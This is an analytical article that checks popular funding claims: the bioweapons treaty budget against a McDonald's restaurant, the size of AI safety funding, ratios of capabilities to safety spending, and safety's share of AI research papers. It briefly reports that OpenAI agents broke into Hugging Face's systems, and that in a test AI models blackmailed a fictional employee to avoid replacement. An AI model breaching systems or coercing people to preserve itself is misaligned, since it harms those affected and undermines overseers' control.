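In the absence of a confirmed budget figure for 2025 or 2026, the workload gives a rough ceiling. Members had 12 days of meetings planned for 2019 and 18 for 2026, an increase of half. Suppose that the whole budget grew by half as well, and that prices rose by 30 percent on top:

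$1.4 million × 1.5 × 1.3 = $2.7 million

That is probably too high, because the Unit gained only one post, but it is still well below the $4.05 million that a company-operated McDonald's cost to run in 2025. The claim therefore very likely still holds in Ord's sense, by a factor of at least about 1.5. It is much less secure against the average for all McDonald's restaurants, which is also about $2.7 million. In 2026, the claim may well be wrong for a typical franchise in a typical country.

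A large budget increase could make the claim false, and one has been under discussion. Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) that the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, told members that the treaty's budget "still mirrors a 20th century view of biological warfare". Meyer warned that the percentage increases needed for the new activities might look striking in isolation, but said the result would still be small compared with what countries have built for nuclear and chemical weapons.

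The members haven't agreed to any of it yet. The session ended without a final report (Guthrie, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, CBW Events, 2025). Three days later, the annual meeting of member states opened with budgetary matters on its agenda. It was scheduled for three days but closed on the first after Russia raised procedural objections, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The Working Group's August 2026 session produced only a procedural report (CBW Events).

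The next session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting that follows will set the date of the next review conference (CBW Events, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, warned in December 2025 that failing to agree then would probably delay the changes until at least 2028. Until members agree, the budget seems unlikely to grow enough to overtake a company-operated McDonald's.

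### From one treaty to the world's spending

A careful version of the claim is that in 2019 the Convention's budget was about half of what McDonald's spent on running one of its own restaurants. Most retellings leave out the year and the fact that McDonald's owned the restaurant, which is forgivable in a single sentence. Some mention the restaurant alongside the three employees the Unit had when it opened in 2006. The claim may also have been true then, but we can't tell from Ord's figures, which are from more than a decade later.

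Changing the scope of the comparison distorts it far more. Ord writes about the international body responsible for the ban, and Wiblin and colleagues also refer only to the Convention. But Ord uses the budget as an example of how little the world spends on existential risk, which makes it easy to conclude that the world spends less on preventing biological weapons than on one McDonald's. That is false, because the budget covers a secretariat and its meetings, not everything that governments, laboratories and health agencies do.

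American spending plans show how wrong it is. The White House once asked Congress for $88.2 billion for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. A commenter on *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* pointed out that the analysis had apparently treated this as an annual budget, when the request covered five years. Spread evenly, it comes to $17.6 billion a year, more than 12,000 times the Convention's 2019 budget.

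This money was only requested, and much of it would have gone towards natural pandemics. But if the United States had spent just 1 percent of the yearly amount on defence against deliberate attacks, that would have been $176 million, enough to run about 60 of Ord's restaurants. "Biosecurity" is broader still, since it usually includes preventing laboratory accidents and detecting natural outbreaks, neither of which is the Convention's job. The restaurant claim covers only one treaty's budget, which is about half the cost of running the restaurant, so adding even a small national programme would make the claim false.

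## How much is spent on AI safety

Comparisons within AI, including the claim that spending on AI development exceeds spending on AI safety by thousands to one, require a figure for worldwide spending on AI safety. National statistics offices don't collect one, so researchers and funders add up grants and guess at what companies and governments spend. Their estimates range from about $50 million for 2020 to well over $1 billion for 2026. Most of the increase reflects higher spending, but some of it comes from counting more kinds of work.

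### Early estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord put spending on AI safety at tens of millions of dollars a year. 80,000 Hours later estimated the total for 2020 at about $50 million, which is consistent with Ord's figure. Both figures cover work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and exclude research on problems such as biased algorithms or privacy.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023) was the first detailed count. McAleese used a similarly narrow definition, research to reduce risks from advanced AI, and went through the funders' grant databases. For 2023, he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Another $4 million or so came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals.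 These grants add up to roughly $80 million. McAleese estimated that AI companies spent another $32 million on their own safety teams, for a total of about $112 million.

He later added up the grants for 2024 and got $111.2 million. This is close to his earlier total, but only the earlier one includes safety teams inside companies. Grants alone rose from about $80 million to $111 million. A figure of "about $110 million" quoted without its scope could refer to either total.

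The 2024 figure was probably much too low. McAleese credited Open Philanthropy with $63.6 million that year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for the same year, more than two and a half times as much. The funder's total covers technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field), and McAleese may have left some of that out. Some grants may also have reached the public database late or never. Using the funder's figure in McAleese's table raises the 2024 total from $111 million to about $216 million. Many comparisons still use a figure of around $100 million for that year, which is probably too low by a factor of two, regardless of how company and government spending is counted.

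### Philanthropy in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's commitments in the same three areas rose to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Because these figures all cover the same areas, they are the best evidence that the growth is real.

Outsiders can only partly check these figures. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants that also tracks other funders, added up Coefficient's public lists of 2025 grants from two funds. The AI fund listed $324.3 million, and the fund for global catastrophic risks more generally listed $85 million. The total of $409 million is the source of the "$400 million" quoted for that year. It is too high by whatever the general fund gave to causes other than AI, and too low by any grants that never appeared in the lists. The omissions can be large.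 For example, Manifund couldn't find the $160 million that Coefficient gave in 2026 to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

The other funders are smaller, but several are growing just as fast. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that both invests and makes grants. Rough figures for all of them look like this:

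| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Origin of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess from the first $130 million of grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
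| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of an announced range |
| Smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million | Mostly announcements |
| Total | About $550 million | About $1,780 million | |

Only some of this money meets McAleese's narrow definition. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes the OpenAI Foundation's programme as covering engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. If each area received an equal share of $250 million, model safety would get about $60 million. Longview's fundraising post *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports more than $50 million directed in 2025, but that sum also covers work on nuclear weapons.

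Two other figures of over $1 billion could be mistaken for annual spending on AI safety. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animals. The other figure comes from critics of the field. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that rich donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who, according to Fortune (2025), traced more than $1 billion to a few philanthropists. That total covers many years, so it can't be compared with a single year's spending, and it includes money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

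Manifund's *Trace*, a database that tries to list every grant, has an even larger cumulative total of about $2.8 billion since 2003. This figure calls for some caution because AI assigns most of the labels that determine which grants count as AI safety, and Manifund fills in its best guesses for funders that don't report.

### Double counting

Funders often give to one another, so adding up their totals counts some dollars twice. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, and both organisations' grants appear in McAleese's count. Open Philanthropy also supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, announced for AI safety in 2023 and 2024. In 2026 a fund called Lightcone Commons began with money from Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune supplies most of Coefficient's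 budget.

Any such double counting probably has little effect on the total. Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the training organisation BlueDot Impact together expect to give away about $30 million in 2026. Even if all of it were already counted elsewhere, the total would fall by less than 2 percent. Longview could cause a larger error, because a donor who follows its advice might report the same gift.

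Adding recipients' reports to funders' reports is a worse mistake, because it can count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces what the research group FAR.AI raised in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The three named funders are already in the table above.

### Money promised and money spent

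Coefficient counts a grant in its total when it commits the money, which may be years before anyone spends it. Its 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Together, these two grants commit more than $138 million but fund only about $58 million of spending a year.

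Nobody outside Coefficient knows the average length of its grants. Suppose that all the funders' grants last two years and recipients spend them evenly. Then recipients would spend half of the 2025 total and half of the 2026 total this year:

($550 million + $1,780 million) ÷ 2 ≈ $1.2 billion

That is about a third less than the $1.78 billion committed. The gap is widest when giving grows quickly, as it is now, and would disappear if giving levelled off.

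The difference between commitments and payments may also explain why Coefficient's figures don't add up. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organisation would give away about $2 billion in 2026. Roughly half of that goes to global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Adding more than $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity brings the total above $2 billion, before counting any spending on farm animals. Heavy rounding could also explain the mismatch.

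Pledges further in the future are even less reliable. A reader of McAleese's overview forecast that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, would give $30 million to AI safety in 2024, assuming it could turn a $600 million gift of cryptocurrency into $300 million and spread that over ten years. McAleese later counted about $5 million. FTX's charitable fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, by McAleese's estimate, then shut down in November. Recipients had to return many of the gifts it made later that year.

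Outstanding charitable pledges are much larger. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest $25 billion in the coming years, which must also fund medical research. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimates that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion of charitable assets, which at a payout of 10 percent would be about $37 billion a year. Donors haven't said how much of this money will go to AI safety.

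FTX is an imperfect precedent. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the view that courts wouldn't claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares even if the industry collapsed. But future gifts could shrink with the share price. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value within two years. A commenter on his draft got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have large holdings in AI, so the older donors may not be able to make up much of the loss.

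### Governments and investors

Governments began funding AI safety in 2023. That April, Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. This was more than the roughly $80 million in private grants that McAleese found for the whole year. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of how the field's research directions grew, concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around that time.

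The conclusion depends on treating Britain's announcement as one year of spending. McAleese's reader, unsure how many years the money would last, counted $20 million for 2024, and by that estimate private donors still spent much more. Other governments started with smaller budgets. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years (about US$7 million a year).

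These are founding sums, and current budgets may be quite different. Even if Britain spent its original £100 million every year, and the United States, Canada and the National Science Foundation kept up their early rates, the total would be about $160 million a year. Budgets can also go unspent, and Berger told Smith that the government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Governments would have to spend more than $1 billion a year to match the private donors in 2026. That seems unlikely, so if governments took the lead in 2023, they have probably lost it.

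Investors have put about $268 million into AI safety startups, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. The investors expect a return, so the startups have to sell something, such as testing or monitoring tools. If the startups spend the money over four years, that adds about $67 million a year.

The venture total depends far more on which companies are included than on how fast they spend. Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety company, had raised over $7 billion by McAleese's last update. Counting that money as safety funding would have multiplied the venture total by more than 25, although Anthropic spends much of it on building and running commercial models.

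### Spending inside AI companies

McAleese's $32 million for companies is an estimate of what it would cost to run their safety teams as independent nonprofits. He covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller London company, and multiplied three numbers for each:

company safety spending = safety researchers × average salary × 2

McAleese multiplied salaries by 2 to account for taxes, benefits, offices and computing. He chose that multiplier after looking at the tax returns of two nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent 1.6 times its wage bill, and Redwood Research spent 3.3 times. His $32 million estimate implies about $16 million in salaries, so the lower multiplier would give $26 million and the higher one $53 million. His range, which also allows for uncertainty about staff and pay, was $19 million to $54 million.

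He thought the estimate was probably too low, because companies use much more computing power than nonprofits do. For example, if a company's safety team cost $50 million a year in pay and overheads and constantly used 5,000 chips that would rent for $2 an hour each, computing would add about $88 million a year. A count of staff costs would then miss well over half of the total.

Even with complete accounts, it would be unclear which work counts as safety. McAleese lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among OpenAI's contributions to safety. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Like other training in following instructions, this also improves the product. One commenter on his overview argued that companies will always pay for some of this training because useful AI needs it, and that some of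 the research may even raise the chance of disaster. On that view, part of the safety budget should be counted as spending on AI development instead.

Security spending is also hard to classify. Guards and encryption stop criminals or foreign governments from stealing a dangerous model, but a company with billions of dollars in trade secrets would buy them anyway. Tests before a release can reveal whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the sales department can use the same tests to learn what the model can do. Content moderation may be the largest category. Facebook said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016. Most of that went on policing what people posted, which few researchers would call AI safety. But an AI company that uses staff and software to keep its chatbot from producing abuse is doing something very similar, and could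 reasonably count the cost as safety spending.

A single decision about what to count as AI safety spending can affect the total more than most of the world's grants do. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help American providers of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, with AI tools, training and technical help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This could be counted because AI has made such attacks easier, so the money reduces harm from AI. But it doesn't make OpenAI's models safer, and some of the billion may consist of OpenAI's own products, which cost the company less to provide than it charges customers. Counted in full, the commitment would add about as much to the total as everything Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

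Either companies or donors may also fund the same kind of safety work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A scientist from Redwood, which runs on philanthropic money, and two researchers from the testing organisation METR then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. An AI company's own staff could have done a similar investigation, but the cost would then have been hidden in the company's payroll.

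AI companies disclose very little about what they spend on safety. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who leads its foundation's resilience programme, writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no amount. The sums that companies announce are mostly for outsiders, such as the $10 million fund that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced in October 2023 and OpenAI's $10 million of research grants that December. American accounting rules require listed companies to report their research and development spending, but not how much of it is for safety.

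### Totals under three definitions

A total that includes companies therefore requires a guess at what they spend. One simple guess is that their spending on safety research has grown as fast as private grants since 2023. In 2025, grants were about 7 times their 2023 level, and in 2026 they will be about 22 times that level. Multiplying McAleese's $32 million by the same factors gives roughly $220 million for 2025 and $710 million for 2026. There is no direct evidence that company spending and grants have grown together, and the true figures could easily be several times higher or lower.

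The middle definition below includes the grants, that guess, and the allowances of $160 million for governments and $67 million for startups. The broad definition adds work that protects people from AI but also has ordinary commercial or security purposes. OpenAI's pledge is the only such item with a usable figure, so the broad totals are minimums. The last column spreads grants over two years and leaves out the pledge because its duration is unknown.

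| Definition | What it includes | 2025 | 2026, as committed | 2026, as probably spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Private grants, including some for cyber and biological defence | $0.55 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Middle | The same, plus company safety research, government institutes and safety startups | $1.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Broad | The same, plus company security, moderation, pre-release testing, instruction training and cyberdefence | More than $1.0 billion | More than $3.7 billion | More than $2.1 billion |

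## Claims that AI outspends safety by thousands to one

Two of the largest ratios in popular use, 2,000 to 1 and 10,000 to 1, are attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2025 the industry's four largest spenders spent about $410 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets. Measured against that sum, the ratios imply annual safety spending of $205 million and $41 million respectively. Private donors alone gave about $550 million to AI safety that year, so the ratios either are out of date or compare something narrower than most listeners would suppose.

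### How the 2,000 to 1 ratio spread

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the American nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, repeated this ratio in interviews from late 2025 to April 2026. He argued more broadly in these interviews that competition pushes AI companies to neglect safety. In March 2026, he told the podcast The Great Simplification that companies are releasing AI "under the maximum incentives to cut corners on safety".

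The wording varies even between two summaries of the same interview. In one, Shortform reports Russell as saying that for every $2,000 spent on AI's power, $1 "goes toward making it safe". In the other, Shortform reports that he estimated a "funding gap" of 2,000 to 1. A machine-written Summify summary of a Harris interview gives the same numbers without mentioning Russell, but there the $1 goes to "AI safety research". Making AI safe could include a company's security guards and content moderators, while safety research wouldn't. Funding could mean what investors put in, which may differ a lot from what companies spend in a year.

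The attribution to Russell probably comes from Harris himself. *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, StationLM's summary of another of his interviews, also lists Russell among the people mentioned, in connection with AI safety research.

Numbers in long, unscripted interviews are often imprecise. In a transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), Harris describes a Meta data centre as almost the size of Manhattan. The host, Chris Williamson, then says it is planned to be four times the size of Central Park, an area less than a quarter of Manhattan's. If the 2,000-to-1 figure were overstated by the same factor, the true ratio would be under 500 to 1.

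### What Russell has said about money

No statement by Russell giving either ratio has been found, so there is no date, definition or calculation to check. He may well have given both in talks or interviews, but in his available statements on AI investment, he compares it with things other than safety spending.

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, a submission to a US Senate forum, cites a figure of $20 billion raised by eight organisations in the first three months of 2023 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant respect. Russell says this was about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for the same period. The foundation's budget was a little under $10 billion a year, so the ratio was closer to eight. Still, he names his source, Ian Hogarth of Britain's Foundation Model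 Taskforce, and compares amounts for the same three months.

In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) mentions plans for trillion-dollar data centres and calls for companies that build provably safe AI on a scale comparable to today's AI companies. According to *Stuart Russell*, TeamDay's summary of a December 2025 interview, he also compared trillion-dollar AGI budgets with the Manhattan Project. Both sources show how much money is going into AI, but neither comparison includes a figure for safety spending.

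The 2,000 to 1 ratio also fits poorly with Russell's idea of safety. In the 2024 talk he calls "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap", because it assumes that AI systems arrive and somebody else must then fix them. He wants developers to build systems that are safe from the start, as he says the aviation and nuclear industries do. A company that worked this way might have no separate safety budget, so its ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending would look terrible or be meaningless, even though its products were safer.

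A 2017 comment shows how a ratio could be credited to Russell by mistake. The commenter, on *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on*, estimated that AI research got something like 100 times as much funding as AI safety research, then quoted Russell on why engineers talk about "building bridges" without adding that the bridges shouldn't fall down. The estimate is the commenter's own, but a hurried reader could easily take it for Russell's. There is no evidence that this happened with the later ratios, though it would explain why their origin is so hard to find.

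### Where the 10,000 comes from

The larger ratio appears in *Safety Research & Resources*, a page on an online wiki about AI risk, last updated in December 2025. The page attributes a "10,000:1 ratio of capabilities to safety investment" to Russell. The ratio probably comes from the figures in the page's next line: more than $100 billion spent by companies on building AGI, compared with about $10 million of "public sector safety research".

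$100 billion ÷ $10 million = 10,000

The division is correct, but it compares different kinds of spending. The $100 billion is private spending on AI, while the $10 million is only public spending on safety research, which excludes donors' grants and the companies' own safety teams. The page's opening summary omits the words "public sector", so all safety research seems to get a ten-thousandth of what capabilities work gets, "or worse".

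Other figures on the page give very different answers:

| Safety spending, from the same wiki page | Amount | Ratio to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety research | About $10 million | 10,000 to 1 |
| Government programmes | About $160 million | 625 to 1 |
| All safety funding | $250 million to $400 million | 250 to 1, up to 400 to 1 |

So even a comparison of private AI spending with public safety spending comes to 625 to 1 if it includes every government on the wiki's list. The $10 million may be an American figure, since it matches both the American safety institute's ceiling for 2024 and one year of the National Science Foundation's programme. If so, the ratio compares companies' spending on AGI with one government's spending on safety research. That would be a fair criticism of the American government, but it wouldn't measure the world's safety spending.

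The wiki's total for all safety funding is also too low. It includes only about $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy and rates that figure's reliability as "High", but the funder reports $168 million for 2024. Correcting that one entry would raise the total to about $410–560 million and lower the ratio to roughly 180–245 to 1.

Elsewhere the same wiki estimates the ratio at 100 to 1 or 150 to 1. The page rates its data on spending ratios as low in quality and advises readers to treat its estimates as orders of magnitude. Even by that standard the estimates disagree, because 100 and 10,000 are two orders of magnitude apart.

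*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* gives another figure in the thousands that is easy to confuse with these. It estimates that the safety spending Jones's analysis would justify is roughly 3,000 to 15,000 times actual safety spending. The lower end comes from dividing $290 billion a year, for the United States alone, by about $100 million. The calculation doesn't use spending on AI development.

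### What can stand on the AI side

"Spending on AI" has several meanings, and the sums involved differ by a factor of more than 50.

The narrowest measure of AI spending is the cost of training runs, in which a company's chips work for weeks or months to produce a new model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Later runs have probably cost more. If the leading companies together carried out twenty large runs in 2025 at $500 million each, they would have spent $10 billion. That is a low figure for capabilities work because it leaves out failed experiments, researchers' pay and the cost of collecting data.

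Research staff are a larger expense. The wiki gives a rough range of 30,000 to 100,000 people working on AI capabilities worldwide. If each costs an employer $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, together they cost between $15 billion and $50 billion a year. Some must earn far less, and a few earn many times more.

The wiki puts venture funding for AI startups at $131.5 billion in 2024. This is money investors paid for shares in young companies, which may take several years to spend it. The total includes funding for companies that merely use AI in other products, as well as companies that do a lot of safety research, such as Anthropic.

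Capital spending is the largest of these sums and probably the one people have in mind when they hear about the AI boom. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). In February 2026, analysts expected AI capital spending in the United States to exceed $600 billion for the year (Fortune, 2026). A later Fortune article reported that by October, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion.

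Much of this money doesn't pay for making AI more powerful. The four companies build data centres to answer customers' questions, run other companies' software, show advertisements and store photographs, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. The equipment also lasts for years, while a safety researcher's salary buys one year of work. If the companies spread the cost of their 2025 and 2026 purchases evenly over five years, those purchases would account for this much of their costs in 2026:

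($410 billion + $740 billion) ÷ 5 = $230 billion

Older equipment would add something, but the total would still be well below $740 billion.

Adding capital spending to venture funding would count some money twice. An AI startup may spend much of what it raises on renting computers, and the company that owns the computers has already recorded the cost of buying them.

Counting commitments that cover several years can make AI spending look even larger. Harris told Williamson that "there's trillions of dollars going into this". The Next Web reported in October 2026 that five companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, which gives his claim some support. But that sum includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Dividing $3 trillion by the grants that donors expect to commit in 2026 gives about 1,700 to 1, close to the ratio Harris uses, though this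 compares up to three decades of spending with one year of grants.

### Working out the ratio

The simplest calculation divides the four companies' capital spending by the private grants that the main funders reported or expected:

2025: $410 billion ÷ $0.55 billion ≈ 745

2026: $740 billion ÷ $1.78 billion ≈ 415

The ratio fell because grants more than tripled while capital spending rose by 80 percent. The wiki describes the gap as stable. In its optimistic scenario, safety funding reaches about $1 billion a year by 2028, but donors probably already give more than that.

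If recipients spend each grant over two years, the safety totals fall to about $380 million and $1.2 billion, and the ratios rise to about 1,070 and 620. The ratio of 1,070 is the highest the figures support without narrowing the definition of safety, and it is only about half of 2,000.

With the allowances for companies, governments and startups, the safety total is about $1.0 billion for 2025 and $2.7 billion for 2026. The company allowance is a guess, but leaving it out would mean assuming that AI companies spend nothing on safety.

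| AI side | Safety side | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending by the four companies | Private grants, as probably spent | 1,070 to 1 | 620 to 1 |
| All capital spending by the four companies | Private grants, as committed | 745 to 1 | 415 to 1 |
| All capital spending by the four companies | Grants plus companies, governments and startups | 410 to 1 | 275 to 1 |
| One third of that capital spending | Grants plus companies, governments and startups | 135 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
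| Pay and overheads of capabilities researchers | Grants plus companies, governments and startups | 15 to 1, up to 50 to 1 | Not estimated |
| Large training runs only | Grants plus companies, governments and startups | 10 to 1 | Not estimated |

The row for one third of capital spending is based on the assumption that the other two thirds serves customers or has nothing to do with AI. Nobody has published the true share. If it were a half, the ratios would be about 205 to 1 and 135 to 1, close to the 100 to 1 and 150 to 1 found elsewhere on the wiki. They are probably the fairest estimates of how much more money goes to making AI powerful than to making it safe, because they are meant to leave out the cost of serving customers.

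Another weakness of the capital spending rows is that they count none of the $740 billion as safety spending, although safety researchers use the same data centres as everyone else. If the four companies devote just 1 percent of it to equipment for safety research, that is $7.4 billion, nearly three times the whole safety total for 2026. Moving that amount to the safety side would change the ratio from about 275 to 1 to about 73 to 1.

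Harris mentions a case of this hidden spending in an April 2026 interview, also transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He describes a test in which AI models blackmailed an employee of a fictional company to avoid being replaced, and adds that Anthropic then trained a model to do this much less often. That training was safety work, and it must have cost something in staff and computing. But Anthropic paid for it from the same budget as the rest of its training, so it wouldn't appear in a list of grants, and an outsider might well count it as capabilities spending.

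### What it would take to reach thousands to one

If all $740 billion is counted as AI spending in 2026, the 2,000 to 1 ratio is right only if the world spends no more than $370 million on safety that year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone. For a ratio of 10,000 to 1, the limit would be $74 million, less than half of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving gave to a single organisation, Resolution.

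The ratio of 2,000 to 1 looks much better for 2024. The four companies' capital spending that year was roughly $230 billion, and McAleese had counted $111 million of safety grants:

$230 billion ÷ $0.111 billion ≈ 2,070

The figures on both sides of this calculation were reasonable at the time, and the ratio may have come from them, although other pairs of numbers could give the same answer. Replacing McAleese's entry for Open Philanthropy with the funder's own total nearly halves the result, to about 1,065. Counting spending on company safety teams would reduce it further. So the ratio was probably too high even for 2024, and since then safety grants have grown faster than capital spending.

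A very narrow definition of safety can still produce a ratio of 2,000 to 1 for 2025. If only a third of the $550 million of grants paid for technical research on making AI systems safe, the safety total would be about $183 million and the ratio about 2,240 to 1. But this combines the narrowest count of safety spending, which leaves out companies' own safety teams, with the widest count of AI spending, which includes warehouses. Adding the guess of $220 million for those teams lowers the ratio to about 1,000 to 1.

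The ratios are largest when the safety side includes only government spending, which is perhaps $160 million a year. The four companies' capital spending was about 2,600 times that amount in 2025 and could be about 4,600 times that amount in 2026. Big technology companies therefore do invest thousands of dollars for every dollar that governments spend on AI safety. Campaigners who want governments to do more could reasonably use this ratio, as long as they specify that it counts only government spending on safety.

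AI development gets far more money than AI safety whichever of these choices is made. In 2025, large training runs alone cost about ten times the safety total. The gap could close only if the two definitions were mismatched, for example by counting security, moderation and instruction training as safety while leaving researchers' pay and failed experiments out of AI development. That comparison would be as lopsided as the 10,000 to 1 ratio, but in the opposite direction.

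"Hundreds to one" is accurate for capital spending, at least until companies reveal how much of their computing goes to safety research. For research staff or training runs, tens to one is closer. A speaker could say that in 2026 four technology companies plan to spend about $275 on data centres and other assets for every $1 the world commits to AI safety.

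## Safety as one or two percent of AI research papers

Research papers are easier to count than dollars because journals, conferences and online archives list them openly. The claim that safety makes up 1 or 2 percent of AI research papers is therefore easier to check than any of the spending ratios, although it is hard to decide which papers are about safety.

### Dung beetles and human extinction

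Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used paper counts to argue that scholars neglect humanity's survival. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for papers on human extinction and several less important subjects, and found more on dung beetles than on human extinction. A journalist writing in Popular Science, in *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, called Bostrom's complaint "amusingly wrong-headed" because somebody will devote a career to any topic that exists. This objection doesn't explain why human extinction has fewer experts than dung beetles.

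The claim later circulated under the name of Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague, whom Vox quoted. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* describes an attempt to check it in February 2019 with Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. A search for dung beetles found 1,830 items dated 2018 or later. The margin depended on what the author set against them:

| Search terms | Results | Margin |
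|---|---|---|
| "Human extinction" | 449 | 4.1 |
| The same, plus "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" | 940 | 1.9 |
| The same, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma ray bursts | 1,180 | 1.6 |

The result reversed when the author excluded items that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. The count for dung beetles fell to 1,080, while the count from the longest search for risks hardly changed. The author then read a sample from both sets of results. The dung beetle papers were all about dung beetles, but many of the others had nothing to do with existential risk, so there were probably more papers on dung beetles than on existential risk after all.

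A keyword search counts the papers that contain a phrase, and these can be quite different from the papers about the subject. The author also doubted that the comparison could measure total investment, since governments and others outside academia probably spend far more on the risk of human extinction than on dung beetles.

### How Georgetown counted safety articles

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) used a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort articles, to count AI safety articles in two reports. In 2024, *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 appeared from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of AI research. A year later, *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, again about 2 percent. The second result only weakly confirms the first, because the two periods share five years and ETO used the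 same method for both.

The articles come from a database that combines five sources and now holds more than 280 million scholarly works. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the database, one program picks out the articles about AI, and a second identifies which of those concern safety. To build the second program, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 rules, mostly keyword matches, to predict those marks. They used the rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, and trained the program on those labels.

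Other Georgetown researchers independently marked 256 of the articles using the same written definition, and agreed with the first reader 75 percent of the time.

In ETO's tests, about 73 percent of the articles that the classifier marked as safety research belonged there, and it found about 80 percent of those that did. If these rates held for the whole database, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out:

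30,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 27,500

ETO's scores may not hold for AI research generally, because staff took many of the test articles from places where safety research was likely to turn up. The scores imply that about three in ten test articles were about safety, a far higher proportion than in AI research generally. When nearly all articles are irrelevant, even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate the safety count. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 percent of them as safety research, it would produce 12,000 false positives, equal to two fifths of the safety count.

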